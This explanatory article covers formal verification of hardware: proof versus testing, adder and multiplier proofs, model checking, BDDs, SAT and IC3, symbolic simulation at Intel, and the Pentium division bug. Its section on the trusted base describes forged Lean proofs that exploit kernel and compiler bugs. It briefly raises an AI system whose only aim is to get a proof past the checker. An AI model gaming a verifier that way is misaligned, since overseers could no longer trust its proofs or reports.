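# Formal verification of AI systems: what proof achieved for hardware circuits and whether it can scale to advanced AI

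## What does it mean to prove that a system is correct?

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for all allowed inputs. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The system may be a computer chip, a program, a communication protocol or, more recently, a neural network. The usual alternative is testing, in which an engineer runs the system on some inputs and compares the results with the ones she expected. According to IEEE's *Formal verification*, testing examines a finite set of runs, while a proof covers every possible behaviour, but only within the assumptions of the mathematical model the proof uses. Those assumptions matter a great deal for both chips and AI.

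### Testing and proof

Dijkstra (1970) made the classic case for proof in *Notes on Structured Programming*, arguing that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain. His example was a computer at his university in Eindhoven with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and one multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the pairs, which can miss entire classes of awkward inputs.

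Dijkstra argued that a multiplier must get all 2^54 products right, even though it will compute only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones. A programmer writes "x times y" without knowing what x and y will be, and she can do so only if the multiplier is right for any values. The more components a system has, the more reliable each one must be. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. For 1,000 components that are each 99 percent likely to be correct, that is about 1 in 23,000.

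Systems with many parts running at once are even harder to test. Clarke and Kurshan (1996), in *Computer-aided verification*, gave the examples of telephone switches and of processors that execute many instructions in parallel. Engineers could test such a system day and night for a year, get through billions of cases, and still miss most of the ways in which its parts can interact.

However, when a system has few possible inputs, an engineer can test every one, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the tests then amount to a proof.

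### Model, specification and argument

According to *formal verification* (Shukla, 2004), an entry in an online dictionary of algorithms, any proof that a system is correct needs a formal specification of the requirement, a formal model of the implementation, and precise rules of inference for showing that the model satisfies the specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system, and strictly speaking the proof is about this description. It applies to the physical system only as far as the description is accurate.

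A full adder, the circuit that adds one column of two binary numbers, is small enough to show the whole procedure. It takes three bits (a and b from the two numbers, and a carry-in from the column to the right) and produces a sum bit and a carry-out for the column to the left.

The model consists of five logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is.

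- p = a XOR b
- g = a AND b
- h = p AND carry-in
- sum = p XOR carry-in
- carry-out = g OR h

The specification is a line of ordinary arithmetic with no gates in it:

a + b + carry-in = 2 × carry-out + sum

The factor of 2 is there because a carry is worth twice as much as a bit in the current column. Checking all eight possible inputs is enough for the proof.

| a | b | carry-in | p | g | h | carry-out | sum | a + b + carry-in | 2 × carry-out + sum |
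|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns agree in every row, and there are no other rows, so the circuit meets its specification.

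Suppose the designer forgot the gate h and took the carry-out from g alone. The faulty circuit still gives the right answer in six of the eight rows. It fails, for example, when a = 0, b = 1 and carry-in = 1, because the inputs add up to 2 but both outputs are 0. An input or run that breaks the specification, like this one, is called a counterexample. An engineer who tested only with a carry-in of 0 would have missed the error.

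Processors add 64-bit numbers, which form too many pairs to check with the table. There are 2^128 pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and checking a billion per second would take about 10^22 years, roughly 800 billion times the age of the universe.

A proof can still cover all those pairs, provided that it uses the way the circuit is put together. Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs* makes this point about the Eindhoven multiplier: as long as we treat a mechanism as a black box, testing is all we can do, but if we look inside, reasoning can take the place of most of the cases. The simplest 64-bit adder is a chain of 64 full adders, each of which hands its carry-out to the next. Write A_n and B_n for the numbers that the lowest n bits of the two inputs form, S_n for the number that the lowest n sum bits form, and c_n for the carry that leaves the nth adder, with c_0 = 0 entering the first. The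 claim is that for every n

A_n + B_n = 2^n × c_n + S_n

For n = 0 both sides are zero. Suppose the claim holds for some n. The next adder in the chain receives the next bits a and b together with c_n, and by the eight-row table, a + b + c_n = 2 × c_(n+1) + s, where s is its sum bit. Multiply this equation by 2^n and add it to the claim for n. The term 2^n × c_n cancels, leaving the claim for n + 1. By induction the claim holds for n = 64, so eight rows and one step of algebra are enough to cover all 2^128 cases. Many circuits have a less regular structure, which makes an argument of this kind much harder to find.

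### Verifiers, proof assistants and the trusted base

Engineers leave most of this work to programs. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that fills in the whole table is both, but it would take far too long on a 64-bit adder. A program that always returns "not proved" is sound but useless. Many practical verifiers are sound but give up completeness for speed. When such a tool fails to find a proof, the property may be false, or it may be true but the tool can't prove it.

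A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or ACL2, is a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person or a machine. The checking is mechanical, even though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does the checking, so a mistake elsewhere in the software should not cause Lean to accept a false theorem. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels that users can run to check a proof a second time.

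A proof still depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the real system: the specification, assumptions, proof checker, compiler and hardware. The software in that base can fail. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory, that was accepted by Lean's kernel, its proof checker. According to a release note (Lean, 2026), a malicious program running inside the proof assistant could make the kernel accept any theorem, and version 4.32.2, released on 28 July, fixed the fault. The separate checker nanoda did not share the fault, but a forger could use the same proof to exploit an unrelated bug in nanoda, so a second kernel was a weaker safeguard than it appears. An earlier release note (Lean, 2026) reports a fix for another kernel bug six days before.

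The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine, can let a false theorem through even when the kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position is extremely distant, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof that used both results could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Users can detect the reliance on the compiler by asking Lean which axioms the proof depends on, because the list includes an extra one that stands for trust in the compiler.

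These forgeries were built deliberately, and an honest author is unlikely to produce one by accident. They are more serious for anyone who accepts proofs from strangers, or from an AI system whose only aim was to get a proof past the checker.

### What a proof does not cover

Even with a flawless proof checker, a verified system could still go wrong. The specification may be wrong or require too little, and a proof that the system meets the specification cannot show whether the specification captures what people wanted. In 2026 AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the common compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. Taken alone, that theorem would also be true of a program that compresses nothing and returns its input unchanged.

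The model may also differ from the real system. The model of the adder above assumes that gates switch instantly, but real gates take time, and a carry may have to pass through all 64 stages. If the processor reads the result too early, it gets a wrong sum even though the proof is valid. TU Graz's *HW Verification* (2023) notes that verification works on models and so cannot guarantee that the factory made the chip correctly. Errors can also enter before manufacturing. By Intel's account, the division bug in its Pentium processor arose when a faulty script left a few values out of a table whose design was probably correct.

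A proof also depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings. Dijkstra proved that a short program computes the remainder when one whole number, a, is divided by another. The program doubles the divisor until it exceeds a, so the proof relies on exact arithmetic for numbers up to 2a. The program can fail on a machine whose largest integer is smaller than 2a, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dijkstra's remedy was to state such requirements openly as conditions the machine must meet. Clarke and Kurshan warned more generally that a verifier may pass a faulty system if the assumptions about that system's environment are false.

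kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. An AI agent set up 16 fuzzers, which are programs that test software on generated inputs, and ran lean-zip more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which nobody had verified. The test looked for crashes and memory errors, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of mistake. Still, it is decent evidence that proof removes bugs where people apply it, and that the places to look for the remaining bugs are the trusted base and the unverified parts.

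### Neural networks and advanced AI

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but networks in practical use have from thousands to many billions of weights. A training procedure sets these weights, rather than an engineer. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps so that the network's outputs on a large set of examples come closer to the desired ones.

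Once training stops, the network is as fixed as an adder, so a precise statement about its behaviour on all inputs is either true or false. But the proof for the adder followed the designer's reasoning about carries, and a trained network has no such reasoning for a proof to follow. Often it has no specification either. A network can learn to recognise pedestrians from thousands of labelled photographs, but nobody has written a formula for which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian.

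Advanced AI here means a general system that makes plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and acts for long periods with little supervision. It typically has a large neural network at its core, but its effects also depend on its tools and on the people and machines it interacts with. Some researchers propose building such systems with proofs of safety, while others doubt that anyone could write the necessary specification or model. Can the kind of proof that shows an adder circuit is correct be extended to such a system, and if so, what would it prove, about which mathematical model, and under which assumptions?

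## Why is it hard to prove even a fixed circuit correct?

Proving a finished circuit correct is hard, even though the circuit never changes and each gate follows a small truth table. The inputs form too many combinations to try, and any memory in the circuit multiplies the number of cases.

Simulating every possible input is impractical even for modest operand sizes. *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, by Pouarz and Agrawal, reports that simulating an operation on all of the roughly 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit operands takes 150 days of processor time. With 32-bit operands there are 4.3 billion times as many pairs, so the same job would take about 1.8 billion years. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, gives the number of possible inputs for a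 single Intel instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers as 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48. It also reports that a simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the chip itself ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation done on a large server farm before manufacturing covered only a few minutes of one real processor's operation.

### How hard the problem is in theory

A circuit without memory computes its outputs from its current inputs alone. Engineers often need to know whether a new version of such a circuit computes the same function as an old one they trust. They can turn this into a yes-or-no problem by feeding the same inputs to both versions, comparing each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, and joining the results with OR gates. The combined circuit outputs 1 exactly when the two versions disagree, so the versions are equivalent if no input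 produces a 1.

Deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1 is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is NP-complete. If such an input exists, anybody can confirm it by running the circuit on it. Proving two circuits equivalent requires showing that no input makes their outputs differ, and nobody knows a form of evidence for this that is short for every pair of circuits. Equivalence checking is co-NP-complete, so a fast method for all circuits would give a fast method for every problem in the class co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. Bryant's lecture slides, *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe the obvious search: assign values to some inputs, work out which other values follow, and backtrack when the two circuits can no longer disagree. Because the search has to rule out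 every assignment, it typically explores a significant fraction of them and takes exponential time.

Most circuits also have memory in the form of flip-flops, which each store one bit from one clock cycle to the next. The circuit's state is the contents of all its flip-flops, so a circuit with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. With 250 bits, which is less than eight 32-bit registers can hold, it has about 1.8 × 10^75. Parts that run in parallel also multiply the number of states, because any state of one part can occur together with any state of another. This exponential growth is called state explosion.

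For a circuit with memory, the basic problem is whether it can ever get from its starting state to a bad one. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and co-NP. A program can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time on some circuits. One reason is that the shortest counterexample can be extremely long. If a fault appears only when a 64-bit counter reaches its highest value, the shortest run that shows it takes about 2^64 steps, or 585 years at a billion steps per second.

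These results are about the hardest circuits to verify at each size. They make it very unlikely that anyone will build a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on all circuits, but they don't imply that any particular design is hard. The induction for the 64-bit adder was short, and engineers build many other circuits out of similarly regular parts. But the results don't guarantee that a given design is easy, either. Each practical method relies on some kind of regularity and tends to fail abruptly without it.

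### Explicit model checking

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a system to test a property. According to *Computer-aided verification*, two teams developed it independently around 1980: Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson at Harvard, and Joseph Sifakis and Jean-Pierre Queille in Grenoble. A model checker begins with the initial state, lists every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and so on until it finds no new states. The search must end because the number of states is finite.

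Suppose a device has three states called idle, busy and waiting, and the property to check is that whenever it starts work it eventually becomes idle again. Idle leads to idle or busy, busy leads to waiting, and waiting leads to idle. The checker works backwards from idle. It marks idle, then marks every state from which all next steps lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it can mark no more. It marks waiting in the first round and busy in the second, so the property holds. If the device can also stay in waiting, perhaps because a reply never arrives, then waiting has a next step to an unmarked state, itself. The checker therefore never marks waiting, and the endless loop there is the counterexample.

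Such counterexamples are one of the method's main attractions, because they lead an engineer directly to the fault. The search is also quick relative to the number of states. But a program that lists states one at a time has to store every state it lists, and *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) put the limit of the explicit methods of its day at about 10^8 reachable states. A circuit with 27 bits of memory can exceed that. Faster computers help little, since a thousandfold increase in capacity allows only about ten more bits.

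### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram, or BDD, stores a function of true/false variables more compactly than a list of its cases. It starts out as a tree of tests. Each test checks one variable and branches left if it is 0 and right if it is 1, and each path ends in a 0 or a 1, the function's value. The full tree for n variables has 2^n ends. A program then shrinks the tree by merging identical parts and removing any test whose two branches lead to the same place.

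If all paths test the variables in the same order, each function has only one fully reduced diagram. For example, the diagram of a function that is always 0 shrinks to a single 0. Two circuits therefore compute the same function exactly when their diagrams are identical, which makes checking equivalence trivial once the diagrams are built. The hard part is building them without running out of memory.

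The order of the variables matters enormously, and Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, a survey with the same title as his slides, gives this example:

(a1 AND b1) OR (a2 AND b2) OR (a3 AND b3)

Suppose we read the variables in the order a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3. If a1 and b1 are both 1, the answer is 1 and we can stop. Otherwise we go on to a2 and don't need to remember which of the two was 0. The diagram has six nodes, one for each variable.

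With the order a1, a2, a3, b1, b2, b3, the diagram has 14 nodes. After three tests, we know all the a's but none of the b's. Each of the eight combinations of a's makes the answer depend on the b's in a different way, so the diagram can't merge any of them. For n pairs of variables, the good order gives 2n nodes and the bad one gives 2(2^n − 1).

| Pairs of variables | Nodes, partners side by side | Nodes, all a's before all b's |
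|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 32 | 64 | about 8.6 billion |
| 64 | 128 | about 3.7 × 10^19 |

The order of the variables also matters for addition. If the order puts matching bits of the two numbers next to each other, the diagram for any bit of the sum grows in proportion to the word length. If it puts all of one number before the other, the diagram grows exponentially. An engineer or a program only needs to find an order that avoids exponential growth, not the best one, and a poor choice never makes the result wrong.

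No such order exists for multiplication. Bryant (1991), in *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, proved that the diagrams for the middle bits of a product grow exponentially under every variable order. His lower bound for two n-bit numbers was 2^(n/8) nodes, and Woelfel (2000), in *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing*, raised it to 2^(n/2)/96. For 64-bit numbers, the older bound is only 256 nodes, which is easily manageable, while the newer one is about 45 million. Both are minimums, and the real diagrams may be much larger.

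The difficulty comes from how long multiplication combines bits. Addition combines each bit of one number with a single bit of the other, and one carry bit passes from column to column. Multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, and each bit is paired with a different bit in each column. Whatever order we put the bits in, most pairs end up far apart. The middle columns are the hardest because they have the most products to add and also receive the carries from all the columns to their right.

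### Symbolic model checking

BDDs can also represent sets of states, which makes model checking possible for far larger circuits. A formula such as "x = 0" describes half of a circuit's states in three symbols, however many states the circuit has. Burch and colleagues used this idea to address state explosion in a paper subtitled "10^20 states and beyond".

The checker needs two functions. T(s, s′) is true if the circuit can go from state s to state s′ in one clock cycle, and R(s) is true if s is among the states found so far. At first R is true only for the starting state. In each round the checker computes

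new R(s′) = R(s′) OR (for some s: R(s) AND T(s, s′))

which adds every state that is one step away from a known one. It performs this operation on entire diagrams and never lists a state. When the new R is the same as the old R, the checker has found all reachable states, and it can compare them with the set of bad ones.

Burch and colleagues tried the method on simple pipelines, circuits that process an instruction in stages like an assembly line. Each pipeline read two numbers from a small set of registers, combined them by addition or XOR, and wrote the result back. With 12-bit registers, a pipeline had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states, some 21 orders of magnitude more than explicit methods could handle. The diagram for T grew only in proportion to the number of bits per register, because they grouped the variables by bit position and only a fixed number of signals, such as the carry,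 passed from each position to the next.

They acknowledged that the method doesn't improve the worst case, and they expected the diagrams to become unmanageable if the pipeline could also multiply, or shift a number by a variable distance, because much more information would then have to pass between bit positions. Even when the diagram for T is small, the diagram for the set of reachable states can be exponentially larger.

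Engineers therefore often simplify the circuit before they check it. *Computer-aided verification* describes a Fujitsu communications chip that duplicated or lost data a few seconds after power-up. Reproducing the fault in simulation would have taken hundreds of millions of cycles, and the chip's 111,000 or so gates were too many for the symbolic model checker SMV. An engineer checked the components separately and found no error in them, then built a concise model of how they were connected, leaving out unrelated hardware and narrowing the data path. In less than half an hour, SMV found a run of just over 50 cycles in which the same address appeared twice in a buffer. The simplified model worked well for finding a bug because the engineers could compare the run with the real chip. If SMV had found nothing, they would still have had to show that their simplifications could not hide an error.

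Some tools produce that argument automatically. The same article describes a Bell Laboratories program that guessed which parts of a digital television decoder mattered for a property, checked whether the guess was safe, and adjusted it if necessary. The component had an estimated 10^30 states, but the program searched only 2.5 million to prove that a buffer in the corrected design could never overflow.

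### SAT solvers and bounded model checking

A BDD describes a function completely, which is more than we need if we only want to know whether a bad run exists. A SAT solver looks for a single assignment of values that makes a formula true. It uses the search described above, and modern solvers also record the cause of each dead end to avoid similar ones later. They routinely handle formulas with a great many variables, although their running time is still exponential in the worst case.

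Bounded model checking turns the search for a faulty run into such a formula. The program makes k + 1 copies of the circuit's state variables, one for each moment from 0 to k, and writes

Start(s_0) AND T(s_0, s_1) AND … AND T(s_(k−1), s_k) AND (Bad(s_0) OR … OR Bad(s_k))

Any assignment that makes this formula true is a counterexample that gives the contents of every flip-flop at every step. If none exists, the circuit cannot go wrong within k steps.

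The method is very good at finding bugs that appear early, and it avoids the problem of choosing a variable order. But the result covers only the first k steps. To prove that the circuit never fails, an engineer has to show that every reachable state lies within k steps of the start, and for the 64-bit counter k would have to be about 2^64. Users also get little guidance when the solver gets stuck. Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022), who verified processors at Intel, complain in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* that if a SAT engine misses a useful simplification, the user sees only a longer running time and doesn't learn how to help it.

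### Induction and IC3

Induction can cover runs of any length without tracing them step by step. We show that the starting state is good and that no single step leads from a good state to a bad one, so the circuit stays good forever. A SAT solver can check both claims with at most two copies of the state, however long the circuit runs.

Many true properties fail this test. For example, a three-bit counter might count from 0 to 4 and then return to 0. From any other value it would add 1, with 7 wrapping round to 0. This counter never shows 7, but the induction step for that property fails. The solver checks every state other than 7, including 6, which the counter can never reach but which would lead to 7.

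We can repair the proof by strengthening the claim to "the value is at most 4". This holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it rules out 7. A claim with the first two properties is called an inductive invariant. We can also repair the proof by assuming several good states in a row. Three are enough here, because only 6 leads to 7, only 5 leads to 6, and nothing leads to 5.

IC3, short for "incremental construction of inductive clauses for indubitable correctness", searches for the stronger claim automatically. It finds that 6 leads to 7 and that only 5 leads to 6. No state leads to 5, because the counter returns to 0 after 4, so IC3 can exclude 5, then 6, and then 7. Excluding states one at a time would take far too long on a real circuit, so whenever IC3 excludes a state, it drops as many details from the state's description as it can, which excludes a large group of similar states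 at once.

IC3 does not need a bound on the length of a run or a long chain of copies of the circuit. In principle, it always finishes on a finite circuit, with either a proof or a counterexample. It works best when a moderate number of simple conditions on individual bits are enough to keep the circuit out of bad states. If safety depends on an arithmetic relation, such as one register always holding the product of two others, there may be no short list of such conditions, and the search can take impractically long. People still write many invariants by hand. Kaivola and colleagues did so for the control logic of the Core i7, where the parts of the circuit depend on each other too much for direct simulation.

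### Theorem proving and the multiplier

In theorem proving, a person works out why the design is correct and a proof assistant checks each step. The number of states is no obstacle. The induction for the 64-bit adder would also work for a million bits, because it never refers to the total width. The limit is human labour. *Computer-aided verification* reports that early theorem provers were difficult for non-experts and generally could not pinpoint the error in a faulty design. A design contains errors for most of its development, so a tool that can only confirm correct designs is useful mainly at the end.

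Engineers get further by combining theorem proving with automatic methods. *Relational STE and Theorem Proving for Formal Verification of Industrial Circuit Designs* (O'Leary, Kaivola and Melham) reports that a typical correctness statement at Intel may break down into tens or even hundreds of properties that a program can check without help. The theorem prover then confirms that these properties together imply the original statement, a step that is easy to get wrong by hand.

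The multiplier is the best example of why the splitting is necessary. Bryant's bound applies only to BDDs, but Pouarz and Agrawal found that even their commercial tool, which combines several methods, could not verify Arm's single-precision or double-precision multipliers from input to output in a reasonable time. The main difficulty was multiplying the mantissas, the strings of significant digits.

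They split the proof along one of the two numbers, a, in steps of a single bit. In the first step all but the lowest two bits of a are zero, and the tool easily proves that the circuit gives the right product with any b. Now suppose the circuit is right whenever a uses only its lowest N bits. Let the next bit, a_N, be free as well, and write a′ for the number that the lower bits form. Then

(a′ + 2^N × a_N) × b = a′ × b + 2^N × a_N × b

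The proof assumes that the circuit computes a′ × b correctly, so the tool only has to prove that turning on the new bit changes the circuit's output by exactly b shifted N places to the left. This is much easier, because most of the hardware does the same work with and without the new bit. A second check confirms that the reference model satisfies the same equation. For the double-precision circuit, the engineers ran one job for the first step and two for each of the 49 further steps. These 99 jobs took about four hours in total.

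Even this stalled at first on the double-precision circuit, because the hardware added its partial products in an order that hid their regularity. The engineers replaced that part of the circuit with plain sums, proved the replacement equivalent to the original, and continued with the simpler version. To do this, they had to understand how the circuit worked internally. Kaivola and Bar Kama warn that such proofs are sensitive to even small design changes, which makes them laborious to maintain.

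Division is harder still. Its BDDs also grow at least exponentially under every variable order, and a typical divider works in rounds, each using the result of the one before, so the formulas grow with every round. According to Kaivola and Bar Kama, dividers are the most difficult datapaths to verify in Intel's current processors. Each divider has to be verified in a series of separately proved stages.

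### Symbolic simulation

In a real processor, much of the difficulty of verifying an operation comes from the logic around it. An Intel processor's execution engine, which carries out computations, has several million gates shared by thousands of different operations. Kaivola and Bar Kama note that the surrounding logic can make even a bitwise OR infeasible to verify. Their main tool is symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of fixed bits, so one run covers many inputs.

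One example is an 8-bit OR on a simple 16-bit arithmetic unit that takes two cycles. The engineer sets the control signals to the fixed values that select this operation, and sets the data inputs to the variables a0 to a15 and b0 to b15 in the one cycle when the circuit reads them. Each gate then computes a formula from the formulas on its inputs. If an AND gate receives a0 and 1, it outputs a0, and if it receives a0 and b0, it outputs "a0 AND b0". Two cycles later, the lowest output bit should carry "a0 OR b0", the next "a1 OR b1", and so on up to the eighth, and the upper eight bits should be zero. The program stores the formulas as BDDs, so it can compare them with the specification immediately. This single run covers all 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit inputs.

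Every other input, and every flip-flop at the start, receives the special value X, which means "unknown". It follows simple rules:

- 0 AND X = 0
- 1 AND X = X
- 0 OR X = X
- 1 OR X = 1

A result with no X is correct whatever values the unknown signals had. Because the run starts with unknown memory contents, the result holds at any point in the circuit's operation, not only just after power-up. Bounded model checking instead starts the run from the circuit's initial state.

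Using X loses information, which makes the method incomplete, though still sound. For example, if a signal and its opposite both enter an AND gate, the true output is always 0. But when the signal is X, its opposite is also X, and the rules give X as the output.

Formula size remains the main limit, because formulas can grow exponentially as they pass through the circuit. Engineers limit this growth by weakening, which means deliberately replacing a value with X. They can weaken a signal throughout the run or only in cycles when the operation doesn't need it. They can also have the simulator discard any formula that exceeds a set size. Weakening is safe because anything the simulator proves with less information is also true with more.

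The difficult part is knowing which signals to discard. Discarding only those with no path of wires to the result removes almost nothing in an execution engine, because results travel back to the inputs and nearly every signal can influence every other. Kaivola and Bar Kama describe a program that removes more by treating each clock cycle separately.

One example is a circuit with an adder, which takes one cycle, and a multiplier, which takes two, that share an output. If a multiplication starts one cycle before an addition, both results reach the output in the same cycle. The property to prove is therefore that an addition gives the right sum provided that no multiplication started in the previous cycle.

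The engineer first has to build this condition into the inputs. Two control signals matter in that previous cycle: "valid", which is 1 if any operation starts, and "multiply", which selects multiplication. They must not both be 1, which leaves three allowed combinations, and a fixed pair of values would cover only one of them. The program therefore sets "valid" to a variable v and "multiply" to "(NOT v) AND m". As v and m range over all their values, the two signals produce exactly the three allowed combinations.

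The program next runs a rough simulation with a low limit on formula size. Most values become X, but the program records every signal that has a definite 0 or 1. One gate combines the two control signals into "v AND (NOT v) AND m", which is always 0. This 0 passes through the multiplier's control logic and reaches the output switch in the same cycle as the sum, so the switch must select the adder.

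The program then works backwards from the result, one cycle at a time, and keeps only the signals that could still affect it. Because the switch selects the adder, the multiplier can't affect the result, so the program sets all of its signals to X. The main simulation then runs on the small part of the circuit that remains. If an unexpected signal remains, the engineer can trace its path to the result and may find a bug or a missing assumption.

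Isolating an operation from the rest of the circuit does not help when the operation itself is hard to verify. Symbolic simulation could verify multiplication in a single proof for 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have only ten mantissa bits, but the formulas for longer formats are too large, so engineers have to split the proof.

### What makes circuits tractable

Several features of circuits make these methods possible. A digital circuit has a finite number of states, so a program could in principle determine exactly which ones it can reach. Its semantics are also exact, because a fixed table defines each gate's output for every input. Tools can translate the designers' source code into a gate-level model automatically, so nobody has to write a separate description of the circuit that might be inaccurate. The model still leaves out electrical effects.

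Most arithmetic units are short pipelines. An operation enters and its result leaves a small, fixed number of cycles later, so a proof can follow one operation from start to finish. Kaivola and colleagues found that the vast majority of the execution units in an Intel processor were simple enough for direct symbolic simulation. That approach worked much less well for control logic, where pipelines constantly affect one another.

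Clean interfaces let engineers verify one part at a time. Intel's team worked on the execution engine as a whole because it was the smallest part of the processor with clean, well-documented connections to the rest. The team also turned its assumptions about the neighbouring parts into automatic checks and ran them during simulations of the full chip. The checks exposed several assumptions that needed correction.

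Finally, floating-point arithmetic has a written standard, IEEE 754, which defines the number formats, how results are rounded and how exceptions such as overflow are signalled. Arm also had a C reference model that gave the expected output bit for bit and had been tested on several earlier projects. Pouarz and Agrawal could compare the circuit with this model after making only minor changes to the model. Other parts of a processor have looser specifications. O'Leary and colleagues give the example of a scheduler, where a natural requirement is that an operation will be scheduled once its inputs are ready, but which of several ready operations goes first is deliberately left open.

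## How far have chip makers got with proof?

Chip makers have proved substantial parts of commercial processors correct, mainly those that do arithmetic. Intel began this work because of a faulty divider.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1993 Intel released the Pentium, which used a faster method of division than its predecessor, the 486. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Ken Shirriff, who examined the chip under a microscope, describes what went wrong. Intel's tests showed in May 1994 that the chip occasionally divided inaccurately. The company considered the fault trivial, because it affected only about one division in nine billion, and quietly corrected the design. That October Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, found that three different Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441. His complaint reached the press within weeks. Intel at first replaced chips only for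 customers who could show that they needed the accuracy, but after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers in December, it agreed to replace all the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

In ordinary long division, each digit of the quotient has to be right before we go on to the next. The Pentium used a method called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, which allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct one that was slightly too large. For example, when dividing 145 by 5, we might choose 3 as the first digit, even though 5 goes into 14 only twice. Then 14 − 15 leaves −1, and bringing down the next digit gives −10 + 5 = −5. We now choose the digit −1, which leaves no remainder, and get the correct quotient, 3 × 10 − 1 = 29.

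The Pentium worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Write d for the divisor and p for the partial remainder, which is the amount still to be divided. In each step the chip chose a digit q and computed

new p = 4 × (p − q × d)

Later digits can correct a poor choice by at most 2/3 of a unit in the current place, because even if all of them are 2, they add only 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3. The digit q must therefore lie within 2/3 of the true ratio p/d.

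| Digit | Safe if p/d lies between |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 and 8/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 and 5/3 |
| 0 | −2/3 and 2/3 |
| −1 | −5/3 and −1/3 |
| −2 | −8/3 and −4/3 |

Because these ranges overlap, the chip could choose a digit from approximate values of p and d. It looked up the digit in a table with 2^11 = 2,048 entries, using seven bits of the partial remainder and four bits of the divisor. If p/d is 2.5, choosing the digit 2 makes the next ratio 4 × (2.5 − 2) = 2, which is within range, but choosing 0 makes it 4 × 2.5 = 10, an error that no later digits can correct.

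The faulty table held 0 in several places that needed a 2. Intel's white paper attributed the error to the script that copied the table into the hardware, and later accounts put the number of missing entries at five. Shirriff read the table off the transistors and found 16 missing entries, of which only five could cause an error. He also disputes Intel's explanation. To save time, the Pentium kept the partial remainder as two separate numbers and added only their leading bits for the lookup, so the chip could look one row too low in the table, a difference of 1/8. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some of the boundaries between digits by 1/8. The topmost boundary, which marks the largest possible remainder, should have stayed where it was. The 16 missing entries are the ones the table would lack if somebody had lowered this boundary too.

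Shirriff's explanation is more convincing than Intel's, because a copying error would be unlikely to follow a mathematical line so closely. However, he could examine only the chip, not the script. His simulations also show why the bug so rarely caused errors. Other choices in the table happened to keep the partial remainder away from 11 of the missing entries, and a division could reach the other five only after an unlikely series of steps.

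The Pentium had a built-in circuit for testing the table, but it could only confirm that the table held the values Intel intended. Intel eventually fixed the table by putting a 2 in every unused entry at the edge, which removed the troublesome boundary and made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

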